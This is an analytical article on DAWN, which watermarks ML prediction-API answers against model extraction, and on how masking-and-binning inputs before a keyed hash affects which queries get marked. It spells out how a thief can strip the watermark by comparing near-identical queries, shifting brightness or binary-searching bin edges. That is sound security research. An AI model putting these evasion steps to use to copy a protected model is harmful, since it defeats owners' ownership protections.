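# Masking and binning inputs so that hash-based decisions survive small changes

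## Decisions made by hashing an input, and why small changes flip them

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of bits, and changing the data even slightly produces an unrelated string. To make a hash-based yes-or-no decision about an input, a system hashes the input together with a secret key, reads the result as a number, and answers yes if the number is below a threshold. This takes little computation and requires no record of earlier inputs, and nobody without the key can predict the answer. But two photographs that differ in one pixel have unrelated hashes, so the system may treat them differently even though no person could tell them apart.

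*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019), a scheme for catching model thieves, uses a hash to choose which customer queries receive a deliberately wrong answer. Because a small change to a query can flip that choice, a thief who compares the answers to two near-identical queries can sometimes spot the wrong one. To counter this, *DAWN* passes the input through a function that ignores small changes before hashing it.

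### Marking the answers of a prediction service

Many companies keep their machine-learning models on their own servers and let customers query them through a prediction API, which might accept an image and return a label. A customer can copy such a model without access to its files. In a model extraction attack, the customer sends many inputs, saves the answers, and trains a new network, called the surrogate, on the pairs. The surrogate then does much the same job as the original.

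Owners had already tried watermarking their models during training by adding a trigger set, a few inputs with wrong labels that only the owner knew. They later checked whether a suspect model repeated those labels. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to explain why extraction usually removes such a watermark. A small network receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also trains it to output 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. A copy trained on the network's answers to ordinary inputs learns the sum rule almost perfectly but nothing about −1. On the secret input, the copy's score stays just under one half, so it outputs 0 and the watermark is lost.

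DAWN puts the watermark in the answers instead. The API returns a false label for fewer than 0.5% of queries, and a thief's model trained on those answers memorises the false labels too. The owner can then show a judge that the suspect model repeats them. Clients send different inputs and so get different watermarks, which lets the owner tell whose queries were used to build the copy. The peer-reviewed version, *DAWN* (2021), appeared at ACM Multimedia. In an outside comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022) found that DAWN was one of only two schemes whose watermark survived distillation, the training of one network on another's outputs.

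The scheme has limits that a better hash would not fix. *Let Them Steal* (2026) points out that a watermark does not stop copying, since the surrogate already exists by the time anyone detects the mark. Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *DynaMarks*, object that some services, such as malware detection or cancer diagnosis, cannot tolerate deliberately false answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still pursues the same aim in a new setting, rewriting a language model's reasoning traces so that any student model trained on them carries a detectable signature.

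### The rule, and one case worked through

DAWN's rule uses HMAC, which combines an ordinary hash function with a secret shared key (Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti, *HMAC*, 1997). NIST's standard *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) specifies it for US government use. DAWN uses SHA-256 as the hash function and splits the 256-bit output in half.

The first 128 bits settle whether to answer falsely. Write K for the model's secret key and ρ for the share of queries the owner wants to mark. The API marks an input x when

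HMAC(K, x)[first 128 bits] < ρ × 2^128.

Those bits form a number that is effectively uniformly distributed between 0 and 2^128 − 1, so a proportion ρ of inputs get a number below the threshold.

The remaining 128 bits choose the false label. The network outputs a probability for each class, and DAWN shuffles the largest of these, using the 128 bits as the key. If the network gives "7" a probability of 0.97 and "1" a probability of 0.02, the client may see the two swapped. A 128-bit key can select any ordering of up to 34 entries, because 34 factorial is slightly smaller than 2^128. An unrestricted shuffle of ten entries would leave the top one in place one time in ten, and the client would then receive the network's own label. The owner has to exclude those cases, because the judge checks that every label in the watermark differs from the protected model's own.

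To choose ρ for MNIST-5L, a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel images, Szyller and colleagues assume that a thief needs 25,600 queries to extract the network. They allow the surrogate to differ from the planted label on up to half of the marked inputs, and they assume that the owner may want to test a separate watermark for each of the API's million clients. Keeping the chance of a false accusation below 2^−64 over all million tests requires a probability below 5.4 × 10^−26 for each test.

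The watermark has 109 inputs. An innocent model with ten classes would have to match at least 55 of the 109 false labels. Assuming it matches each one with probability 1 in 10, the binomial probability of this is about 1.9 × 10^−26, safely under the limit. The rate is then 109 / 25,600, or 0.426%, and the threshold is about 1.4 × 10^36. For honest customers, accuracy drops from 99.1% to 98.7%.

The minimum of 109 marked answers was calculated rather than counted in an experiment. Since the hash treats each input separately, the number of marked answers among 25,600 different queries varies from client to client, with a mean of 109 and a standard deviation of about 10. Nearly half of thieves who stop at exactly 25,600 queries would therefore have fewer marked answers than planned, which would somewhat weaken the proof against them. Raising the marking rate to about 0.52% would cut that proportion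 to roughly 2%.

### Why the decision must be repeatable and keyed

If the API instead decided at random for each query whether to return a false label, a client could send the same image three times and take a majority vote. Two of the three answers would be very unlikely to be false, so the vote would recover the true label. DAWN therefore requires that the same query always get the same answer, whoever sends it, since two clients might compare their answers. An API could meet this requirement by storing every query it had ever answered, but with a hash it only needs to store the key.

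The hash uses a key because SHA-256 is public. Without one, a thief could hash each image, see which ones fell below the threshold, and drop them from the training set. The key makes the marked images look like a random sample, and a client cannot compute in advance whether a given image is marked.

A keyed rule also limits what the owner can claim. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), which studies owners who accuse innocent parties, describes DAWN with an added check in which the judge recomputes each false label from the key and the input. The owner then cannot make up a convincing list of wrong labels afterward, because each label must follow from a key fixed beforehand. The original description of DAWN does not mention this check.

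### How to measure a small change, and what counts as a guarantee

A perturbation is a change δ added to an input x, and it is adversarial when somebody picks it to alter a system's output. The best-known examples concern classifiers. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, define adversarial examples as slightly perturbed inputs on which the network makes a wrong decision, and note that they occur in all deep architectures. An attacker usually has to search for a change that fools a classifier, whereas any change to a hashed input produces a new, unrelated value.

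"Slightly" needs a unit, and researchers use four. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is their ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and L-infinity is the largest single change. Here are three changes to a 28-by-28 image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
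| One pixel, by 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| A 4-by-4 patch, each pixel by 50 | 16 | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| All 784 pixels, each by 1 | 784 | 784 | 28 | 1 |

Of the three changes, the single-pixel change is the smallest by L0 and the largest by L-infinity, and it is the same size as the patch by L2. A claim that a system tolerates "small" changes therefore means little without a norm and a size.

A certificate makes such a claim exact by proving that a system's output at x stays the same for every δ up to a stated size in a stated norm, whatever method the attacker uses to find δ. Brute force works for very small sizes. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels with 255 other values each, so there are 199,920 ways to alter exactly one pixel. If none of them changes the output, the image is certified for L0 up to 1. For two pixels the count rises to about 20 billion, and for changes of at most one grey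 level in every pixel it can reach 3^784, which has 375 digits. Beyond the smallest sizes, a certificate needs a mathematical argument that doesn't rely on trying every change.

Most defences are supported only by a record of failed attacks, and this is true of DAWN's defence against extraction. Szyller and colleagues tested it against PRADA, which relies mainly on synthetic queries, and KnockOff, which uses natural photographs. At least 66% of the planted labels survived in each of the six surrogates. This is good evidence about those two attacks, but an attacker who designs a method with DAWN in mind may do better, for example by comparing near-identical queries.

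A plain keyed hash cannot certify its decisions against changes of any useful size. The smallest possible change to a digital image moves one pixel by one grey level, a distance of 1 in all four norms. Every 28-by-28 image has at least 784 neighbours at that distance. If the hash marks 0.426% of images, the chance that an unmarked image has no marked neighbours is under 4%.

### Comparing near-identical queries

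Szyller and colleagues describe the weakness themselves. A client sends x and then x + δ, where δ is too small to change the classifier's prediction. If the two returned labels differ, the client discards both images and trains on the rest.

A changed hash does not always change the decision, though they write as though it did. When an image is unmarked, its near copy has a different hash but is also unmarked 99.6% of the time. A marked image, however, almost certainly has an unmarked near copy, so the first comparison exposes 99.6% of the images that carry a false label.

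In the MNIST-5L case, the thief loses less than 1% of the images. The thief sends the 25,600 images and one near copy of each. If the classifier itself labels both members of every pair alike, exactly one member is marked in about 217 pairs, and the thief discards those pairs. The expected number of pairs with both members marked is below 0.5, and the two false labels in such a pair would usually differ. The watermark therefore shrinks from the 109 inputs it needed to practically none. The attack doubles the number of queries but requires no new images, and Szyller and colleagues regard access to suitable data as the thief's main limitation.

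A thief who would rather keep every image can send two near copies of each and take the majority label. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a published attack of this general type, the Smoothing Attack, which averages a model's predictions over several altered versions of each input to remove whatever the defender added. A classifier also sometimes gives different labels to two similar images near the border of two classes, even without the defender's interference. A thief who discards images whose labels disagree therefore loses a few good ones but still removes the marks.

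Chakraborty and colleagues judge that DAWN does not protect against a client who sends several similar images of which only one receives a false label. This objection is correct for the rule as stated above, which hashes the raw image. If DAWN applies a mapping before the hash, whether the objection still holds depends on the mapping.

### What a mapping has to do

Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a simplified version of the input. They replace HMAC(K, x) with HMAC(K, M(x)), where M is a function such that M(x) = M(x + δ) for small δ. They write that M could be an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input and discards small disturbances, or a masking-and-binning function. Masking removes a large change to a single pixel, and binning removes small changes to many pixels. They instead use values from a middle layer of the protected network. In their extraction experiments,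 however, they set M to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so the accuracy and watermark figures above are for the plain hash.

Any function M divides the space of possible images into cells, where a cell is the set of all images that M sends to one value. Images in the same cell share one hash, so either all of them are marked or none are. Images in different cells get independent decisions, as under the plain hash. The thief's comparison therefore works on x and x + δ only if they lie in different cells.

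Only the hash uses M's output. The classifier still receives the original image, so the simplification doesn't reduce accuracy for honest customers, however crude it is. The client sees only labels, never M's output. Every image in a cell gets the same decision and the same shuffle of the probabilities, but the shuffle acts on the classifier's output for that particular image. If the classifier ranks the classes differently for x and x + δ, their labels can differ even when both images are in the same cell.

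The owner wants three things from the combination of M and the hash, and they pull against each other.

Consistency means that an input and a slightly changed copy receive the same decision. Larger cells make this more likely. However, an M that sends every image to the same value is perfectly consistent but useless, because a single hash then determines the decision for everyone. With probability 99.6% nobody ever receives a false label, and otherwise everybody always does.

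Unpredictability means that a client cannot work out which inputs carry false labels. The key ensures this between cells but not within one. A thief who recognises one false answer, by knowing the image's true label, can infer that every other input in that cell gets a false label too. Szyller and colleagues acknowledge that if the mapping M is too aggressive, a client may probe the input space for regions that M groups together. They doubt that this would work reliably, because a model's behaviour on synthetic inputs is hard to predict.

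In the MNIST-5L case, about 0.426% of a thief's own queries should be marked, not just 0.426% on average over all the keys the owner might have chosen. With M in place, the hash makes one decision per cell, so if a thief's queries crowd into a few cells, the share that gets marked depends heavily on chance. PRADA shows how that could happen. Its attack starts from 10 real images of each of the ten digits and generates the rest by altering images it already has, so eight rounds of doubling turn 100 images into 25,600. If M were so coarse that each original and its variants, 256 images in all, fell into one cell, the hash would make only 100 decisions. About two times in three it would mark none of them, and the thief would get an unmarked copy. The rest of the time, at least 256 answers would be false, all of them for variants of the same few digits. Cells therefore have to be wide enough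 to absorb the changes a thief would make to disguise a repeated query, but narrow enough that the variants he makes to learn something new still land in different cells.

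## Averaging and binning: what the mask size and bit depth tolerate

Szyller and colleagues describe the masking-and-binning function as follows. A mask of q by q pixels, "sequentially applied" to the image, averages the pixel values. Binning then stores each average in r bits, fewer than the original image's 8. They write that q and r "set an upper bound" on the change δ for which M(x) = M(x + δ), but they suggest no values for either.

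### Pinning down the mapping

The description fits more than one function. The mask M could jump from one q-by-q square to the next, so that each pixel counts towards one average, or move one pixel at a time, so that neighbouring windows overlap. Szyller and colleagues require M to return fewer numbers than it receives, but both versions do. On a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 pixels, q = 4 gives 49 averages with separate squares and 625 with overlapping windows. They don't say how to treat colour either, although the photographs in CIFAR-10, one of their datasets, have separate red, green and blue values for each pixel. They also write the range of the binned values as 0 to 2^r, which is one value more than r bits can hold, so the bins presumably run from 0 to 2^r − 1.

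Let M work on a greyscale image and cut it into separate squares. Liu (2025), in *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization*, defines pixelization in the same way, as a means of hiding people's identities in camera footage. M then has two steps. For each square, it adds up the q² pixels and divides by q² to get the average a. It then divides a by the bin width w = 2^(8−r) and drops the fraction:

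bin number = floor(a / w).

M(x) is the list of bin numbers, and the API hashes that list with its key. With q = 4 and r = 2, the bins are 64 levels wide, with edges at 64, 128 and 192. An average exactly on an edge goes in the bin above. A 28-by-28 image becomes 49 numbers between 0 and 3, which take 98 bits, compared with 6,272 for the original.

### How far a change can move an average

The list passed to the hash changes as soon as one square's average crosses a bin edge. Each square's margin is the distance from its average to the nearest edge it could cross. The outer edges of the bottom and top bins don't count, because an average cannot leave the range from 0 to 255. Let d be the smallest margin over all the squares.

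A perturbation δ shifts the average of a q × q square by the sum of the changes to its pixels, divided by q². The largest possible shift depends on the norm that limits δ. If no pixel changes by more than ε, neither does the average. If the absolute values of the changes add up to ε, the average moves by at most ε/q². If k pixels change, each by at most 255, the average moves by at most 255k/q².

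For the L2 norm, the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of n numbers is at most √n times their Euclidean length. A square has q² pixels, so pixel changes with Euclidean length ε add up to at most q·ε and move the average by at most ε/q.

As long as the shift stays below d, no average can reach an edge:

| Norm of the change | Most it can move one average | M(x) cannot change while |
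|---|---|---|
| L-infinity = ε | ε | ε < d |
| L2 = ε | ε / q | ε < q·d |
| L1 = ε | ε / q² | ε < q²·d |
| L0 = k pixels | 255k / q² | k < q²·d / 255 |

These conditions cover the whole image, because the part of δ inside one square is never larger than all of δ in any of the four norms.

Liu derives the L0 shift to work out how much random noise each average needs to hide any change of up to m pixels in a frame. The noise has to grow in proportion to 255m/b², where b is the side length of the square. A hash-based decision cannot use this noise, because a repeated query would no longer always get the same answer.

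### Why the conditions cannot be loosened

The table gives conditions under which M(x) is safe. For the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, a lemma from Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, shows that these conditions can't be relaxed to allow larger changes. The lemma applies to linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. It gives the exact distance from an input to the threshold, which is the gap between the total and the threshold divided by a norm of the weights. The divisor is the sum of the weights' absolute values for L-infinity distance, their Euclidean length for L2, and the largest absolute value for L1.

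A bin edge in one square is a threshold of this kind. The weights are 1/q² for the square's own pixels and 0 for all others, and the margin is the gap d. The weights add up to 1, their Euclidean length is 1/q, and the largest is 1/q². Dividing d by these three values gives the limits in the table, which are d, q·d and q²·d.

Let d be the smallest margin of any square. Shifting every pixel in that square by d towards the nearer bin edge reaches the L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits. The change has L-infinity size d, L2 size q·d and L1 size q²·d, and it brings the average exactly to the edge. This changes the bin if the average was rising, and if it was falling, any further darkening changes the bin. An attacker has more freedom under L1, because changes in the same direction with the same total move the average equally far, whether they are made to one pixel or spread across the square. For L0,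 the worst case is to change as few pixels as possible by 255 each.

This analysis ignores clipping, the fact that a pixel at 0 cannot get darker and a pixel at 255 cannot get brighter. Clipping can only reduce the attacker's options, so the conditions stay valid, but some images tolerate larger changes than the table lists.

### One square worked through

If q = 4 and r = 2, then w = 64. A square whose 16 pixels average 70 has a margin of 6, because the nearest edge is at 64. Its pixels sum to 1,120, and the average drops below 64 once the sum drops below 1,024. A total fall of 96 leaves the average at exactly 64, still in the same bin, so changing the bin takes a fall of at least 97. Lowering one pixel by 97 levels is enough, and so is lowering fifteen pixels by 6 levels and the last by 7, which is nearly invisible. That second change has an L2 size of 24.3, just over the guaranteed tolerance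 of 24.

Clipping limits how far an attacker can darken this square, because no pixel can fall below 0. If one of its pixels has the value 200, lowering that pixel to 103 changes the bin. If all sixteen pixels have the value 70, no single pixel can fall by more than 70, and the attacker needs to change two. Scanned digits contain many pure black pixels, which protects them somewhat. If eight pixels of the square have the value 140 and eight are black, darkening the whole square affects only the eight brighter pixels. The bin then stays the same for a darkening of up to 12 levels, about twice what the table guarantees, and changes at 13.

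With an average of 96, the square sits in the middle of its bin and has a margin of 32. The sum is 1,536, and it must rise by 512 or fall by 513 to leave the bin. Two pixels can change the sum by at most 510, so at least three must change. If every pixel is 96, each can rise by only 159, so at least four must change.

So two squares with the same settings, which might sit side by side in one photograph, differ fivefold in how much change they tolerate. The image tolerates only as much as the weaker square, because the thief needs just one average to cross a bin edge.

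### What a larger mask buys

A larger mask reduces the effect of changes to a few pixels. Changing one pixel can shift an average by up to 64 levels with q = 2, 16 with q = 4 and 4 with q = 8.

Whether an image's hash survives a large change to a single pixel depends on both the mask size and the bin width. The claim that masking mitigates such a change holds only if q²·d is more than 255, where d is the distance from the square's average to the nearest bin edge. In a bin with an edge on both sides, d is at most half the bin width w, so even the best-placed square can absorb one pixel going from black to white only if q²·w is more than 510. With r = 3, the bins are 32 levels wide and a mask of q = 4 barely passes, since 16 × 32 is 512. With r = 7, which the description also allows, the bins are 2 levels wide and q has to be at least 16.

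The effect of a change depends on its shape and position as well as its size. Changing one pixel by 200 and changing each pixel of a 4-by-4 patch by 50 are the same size in L2. With q = 4, the single pixel moves one average by 12.5. The patch moves one average by 50 if it lines up with a square, or four averages by 12.5 each if it straddles four squares equally. The L0 condition covers the worst case, in which all the changed pixels fall in the same square, so an image can withstand more changes when they are scattered. If every margin is 32, the image withstands two arbitrary pixel changes in each of its 49 squares, or 98 in all, though three in one square could alter the result.

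Averaging also suppresses random noise. If each pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average of q² pixels has noise with standard deviation σ/q, since the errors partly cancel. With σ = 10, the earlier square with an average of 70 has noise with standard deviation 2.5 in its average, which falls below 64 about 0.8% of the time. A single pixel of value 70, binned without averaging, would fall below 64 about 27% of the time. Even with averaging, if all 49 squares in an image averaged 70, at least one would change bins in roughly a third of noisy copies.

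Franceschi and colleagues derive the same effect for linear classifiers in general. They compare the size at which random noise starts to flip an answer with the smallest change that can flip it. For noise drawn uniformly within an L-infinity limit, the ratio is on the order of the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by their Euclidean length, which is q for a q-by-q average. They also note that a classifier that uses only one component of its input gets no such benefit. Binning without a mask (q = 1) is such a case.

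A larger mask does not protect against a uniform shift in brightness. If every pixel gets darker by 7 levels, so does every average, whatever the size of the square, and an average of 70 drops to 63 and changes bins. This is the shift that reached the limits in the table, and for L-infinity the limit is d for every q. A thief can try it without knowing the mapping, since brightening or darkening a whole picture by a few levels moves all the averages at once and leaves the subject just as recognisable.

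The claim that a larger mask helps also assumes that the margin stays the same, and for a given image it may not. Suppose four neighbouring 2-by-2 squares have averages of 32, 32, 96 and 96. With r = 2, each has a margin of 32. Merging them into one 4-by-4 square gives an average of 64, exactly on a bin edge, so darkening a single pixel by one level changes the result.

### What fewer bits buy

Removing one bit doubles the width of the bins, which doubles the largest possible margin, the tolerance in L-infinity, L2 and L1, and the brightness shift that a square can tolerate. The number of changed pixels it can tolerate roughly doubles.

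Another advantage of lowering r over raising q is that it never reduces an image's distance to the nearest bin edge. The only edge for r = 1 is at 128, and the edges for r = 2 are at 64, 128 and 192. Each further bit adds edges between the existing ones, so removing a bit only deletes edges.

That property depends on the rounding rule. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses a different one. The paper's method detects manipulated images by comparing a classifier's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. To simplify the image, it scales pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies by 2^r − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides again. For r = 2 this puts the edges at 42.5, 127.5 and 212.5 on the usual scale, so the two middle bins are 85 levels wide and the two end bins half that. The largest possible margin is 42.5 in every bin. But the edges for r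 = 2 are not all among the edges for r = 3, so a value close to 42.5 has a margin of about 12 with three bits and almost none with two. An owner who wants to be sure that coarser bins never reduce the margin should use the equal-width bins.

With one bit, the only edge is at 0.5. Xu and colleagues point out that a change of up to 0.30 in either direction does not alter the rounded value of any pixel that started below 0.20 or at 0.80 and above. Pixels between those values are closer to the edge, so a change of that size can alter their rounded value.

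Experiments by Xu and colleagues on MNIST bear on the division of labour that Szyller and colleagues propose. Rounding worked better than smoothing against small changes to many pixels, but worse against large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues altered images until a neural network got every one of them wrong, then tested it again on simplified versions. Rounding to one bit restored accuracy from 0% to 100% on images altered by a strong L-infinity attack, which makes small changes to many pixels. Accuracy stayed at 0% on images altered by an L0 attack from the same family, which changes about 5% of the pixels by as much as it can. A 3-by-3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, raised accuracy to between 59% and 67% on the L0 attack, but only to between 43% and 46% on the L-infinity attack.

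These figures do not carry over to a hash. The attacker in these tests did not know about the simplification, and a classifier can still recognise a digit when a few simplified pixels are wrong, whereas a keyed hash gives an unrelated result if one bin number out of 49 differs. Median smoothing also differs from the averaging that Szyller and colleagues chose. One extreme pixel in a flat area hardly affects a median but moves a 3-by-3 average by up to 28 levels. However, if five pixels of a window are black and four are white, turning one black pixel white moves the median from 0 to 255 and the average by only 28.

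### Overlap, colour and awkward image sizes

Overlapping windows would make the mapping less tolerant. The same four conditions would apply to each window, but the smallest margin would be taken over 625 averages instead of 49. The 49 separate squares are among the 625 windows, so d could only stay the same or shrink. A patch attack would also be easier, because a 4-by-4 patch would exactly cover a window wherever it was placed, without having to line up with a grid.

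For colour images, the owner could average the red, green and blue values separately. This gives three times as many averages, and the conditions hold with d as the smallest margin over all three colours. A changed pixel still moves each average by at most 255/q². Averaging all three colours into one number gives the same L-infinity and L0 conditions and larger limits in L2 and L1, because each average covers 3q² values. But a pure red area and a pure blue area then have the same average. Szyller and colleagues also protected a network that reads traffic signs, where colour can change the meaning, and their mapping would give the same marking decision to two signs that differ only in whether an area is pure red or pure blue.

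If q does not divide the width of the image, some squares at the border are incomplete. Liu gives one procedure that averages the remaining pixels and another that fills the gap by mirroring pixels at the border. Both make these squares more sensitive to a change in one pixel. With q = 5 on a 28-by-28 image, the last corner square has 9 real pixels. If M averages only those, changing one pixel can move the result by 28 levels, compared with 10 in a complete square. If M mirrors the border, some corner pixels count four times among the 25, so changing one can move the average by 41 levels. An owner can avoid the problem by setting q to 2, 4, 7 or 14, the divisors of 28 other than 1 and 28.

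### A ceiling without a floor

That leaves the claim that q and r "set an upper bound" on the change that the mapping tolerates. The wording allows several meanings.

No choice of mask size q and bit depth r guarantees that changes below some fixed size leave M(x) the same for every image. If every pixel in an image has the value w, every average sits exactly on the edge of a bin. Lowering one pixel by one level, the smallest possible change, then moves the average of its square into the bin below.

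Xu and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this against one-bit rounding. An image whose pixels all have values of 0.49 or 0.51 looks evenly grey to a person, but rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. Averaging does not prevent this, because the attacker can give the same value to all the pixels of a square. With q = 4 and r = 1, a 28-by-28 image made of squares at levels 125 and 130 can produce any of 2^49 outputs, each with its own hash. Such images would be unusual inputs for a digit classifier, and they don't show how often ordinary images come close to an edge, but a guarantee against an attacker has to cover any image the attacker might choose.

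An upper bound on δ also cannot be taken literally as a limit on the size of change the mapping tolerates, because even the largest possible change can leave the output the same. One example is a fine chequerboard of black and white pixels and its negative, in which every pixel has the opposite colour. With q = 4, every square of both images contains eight black and eight white pixels and averages 127.5, so M sends the two images to the same value. Yet they are as far apart as two 28-by-28 images can be: every pixel differs by 255, and the L2 distance is 7,140. The mapping depends only on the 49 averages, so a change that preserves them does not affect its output. Such changes cover 735 of the 784 independent directions in which an image can change.

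What q and r do limit is the size up to which an image can tolerate every change. If an average lies in an inner bin, one with an edge on each side, then the nearer edge is at most w/2 away. An average in the bottom bin can be up to w from its only edge, when the square is black, and one in the top bin up to w − 1, when it is white. The whole image has the tolerance of its weakest square, so a single square in an inner bin holds it to w/2. Most scanned digits probably contain one, because a pen stroke usually covers some squares only in part. With the equal bins and a 28-by-28 image, the most that an image with such a square can be sure to tolerate is as follows (L-infinity, L2 and L1 changes have to stay below the stated values):

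| Mask size q | Bit depth r | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Any change to this many pixels | Bits passed to the hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 0 | 392 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2 | 98 |
| 7 | 2 | 32 | 224 | 1,568 | 6 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1 | 147 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 0 | 196 |

These are best cases, for an image whose weakest square has an average in the exact middle of an inner bin. Clipping can raise them somewhat when most pixels are pure black or white. For example, a 4-by-4 square with six white pixels, nine black ones and one of value 6 averages 96. It withstands any change of up to 51 levels per pixel because its white pixels cannot get brighter and its black ones cannot get darker. The last column shows the drawback for the owner. With q = 7 and r = 2, the mapping has only 2^32 possible outputs, and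 real digits use a small part of them, so more of a client's queries share a decision.

A ceiling like this can rule settings out. If the owner wants decisions to survive a brightness shift of 10 levels in either direction, r = 4 cannot provide that for any image with a square in an inner bin, whatever the value of q. The ceiling cannot show that a setting is good enough, because the actual tolerance under that setting can still be zero.

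A certificate exists for each image separately. Anyone who knows q and r can compute the averages, find the smallest margin and read off the conditions in one pass over the pixels. But the bin edges are the same for every image and client, so a thief who learns or guesses q and r can also look for queries with small margins, or nudge an ordinary photograph until one of its averages lies next to an edge. Szyller and colleagues call M a secret function, but q and r have few plausible values, so the secrecy would have to come from something harder to guess, such as a random offset for the bins.

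## Inputs near a bin edge: why no mapping is stable everywhere

When the averages of a flat grey image all sit on a bin edge, the smallest possible change to the image can alter the output of the masking-and-binning function. A different mapping would move the edges, but every useful mapping has edges somewhere.

### A chain of small steps

Suppose a mapping M gives the same value to any two images within some fixed distance e of each other in the L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm. Take any two images x and y, and divide the straight line between them into steps no longer than e. M has the same value at both ends of every step, so M(x) = M(y). M therefore maps all images to one value, and the hash-based decision is the same for every image.

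Pixels in a digital image take only whole values, so the line becomes a series of steps, the smallest of which changes one pixel by one level. Turning one 28-by-28 image into another takes at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 such steps, and every image along the way is a valid input. If no step ever changes M's output, M gives the same output for all images. If a step can change every pixel by one level at once, 255 steps are enough.

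The argument assumes only that the output depends on nothing but the image, so it covers the final yes-or-no decision as well as M. Crossing one of M's edges usually leaves the decision unchanged, because two neighbouring cells are usually both unmarked. But if the API marks one image and leaves another unmarked, any staircase between them contains two images that differ by one grey level in one pixel and get different decisions. The key doesn't prevent this, because under any one key the decision is still a fixed function of the image.

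A thief can also use the staircase to find an edge. Starting with a marked and an unmarked picture of the same digit, the thief queries the image halfway along the staircase, keeps the half that still has one marked and one unmarked end, and repeats. After about 18 queries, the thief has two neighbouring images on either side of an edge, provided the classifier itself reads every image along the staircase as that digit.

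Using fresh randomness for each answer fails for a similar reason. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for an algorithm that estimates a coin's bias from n tosses and must return one fixed estimate per coin with probability at least 2/3. In a row of coins whose biases rise in steps of 1/(10n), the results of n tosses of neighbouring coins are so alike that any output's probability differs by at most 1/10 between them. The first coin's fixed estimate must therefore come up on the second coin with probability at least 2/3 − 1/10, which is more than one half, so it is the second coin's fixed estimate too. By the same argument, every coin in the row has the same fixed estimate, including two whose biases are too far apart to share one.

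*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that no classifier that gives more than one answer is robust at every point, and that a proof of robustness at chosen points doesn't extend to the rest. The paper also concludes that the robustness of such classifiers cannot be certified for any size of change. That is correct for a classifier as a whole, but the certificate for a single image still holds, and for M it requires only the smallest margin.

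The chain argument fails if some of the images along the chain can never occur. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier is robust to changes of size ε at each of two points, and labels them differently, the points are more than 2ε apart. If customers' images came in clusters separated by gaps that wide, M could be constant on each cluster and have all its edges in the gaps. But a prediction API answers any array of pixels, so the thief can send images that fall in the gaps.

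### How many images lie near an edge

Edges would matter little if images rarely came close to them. A simple model gives a first estimate. Treat the p averages of an image as independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 256. With r bits there are 2^r − 1 edges that an average can cross. A change of up to e levels in every pixel can push an average over an edge if it starts within e of it, so each edge endangers a strip 2e wide. As long as the strips don't overlap, all p averages are safe with probability

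(1 − 2e(2^r − 1)/256)^p.

With r = 2 and e = 1, the three strips cover 6 of the 256 levels, or 2.3%. That is small for one average, but a 28-by-28 image has 49 averages with q = 4, and all 49 are safe only 31% of the time. With q = 7 there are 16 averages, and all are safe 68% of the time. With q = 14 there are four, and all are safe 91% of the time.

| q | r | Possible outputs of M | Safe for e = 1 | Safe for e = 4 | Safe for e = 8 |
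|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2^98 | 31% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 7 | 2 | 2^32 | 68% | 21% | 4% |
| 14 | 2 | 256 | 91% | 67% | 44% |
| 4 | 1 | 2^49 | 68% | 21% | 4% |
| 7 | 1 | 65,536 | 88% | 60% | 36% |
| 14 | 4 | 65,536 | 61% | 8% | under 0.01% |

With q = 4 and r = 2, darkening a whole image by one level moves at least one average into another bin 44% of the time. If the thief in the MNIST-5L case sends one such copy of every image, the thief can identify about 48 of the 109 marked images because their labels change. The surrogate would then have to learn 55 of the remaining 61 false labels for the owner's proof to succeed. Sending a second copy, one level brighter, leaves about 34 marked images unidentified, too few for the proof to succeed.

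Larger images are less likely to be safe. The 32-by-32 colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 64 squares with q = 4, hence 192 averages if M treats red, green and blue separately. Under the model, the chance that all 192 are safe from a one-level change is about 1%. Szyller and colleagues also protected networks that take 224-by-224 images, which have 9,408 averages at that mask size, so practically none of those images would be safe. Dunkelman, Geyzel and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent High Dimensional Rounding with Side Information*, remark more generally that in high dimensions almost every point is likely to be near a boundary.

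The instability near bin edges may not be specific to square grids. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that when several classes are spread over a high-dimensional cube, most points are close in L2 distance to a point of another class, wherever the class boundaries lie. "Marked" and "unmarked" are two such classes. The theorem has an exception for data concentrated in a small part of the cube, and its guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity changes.

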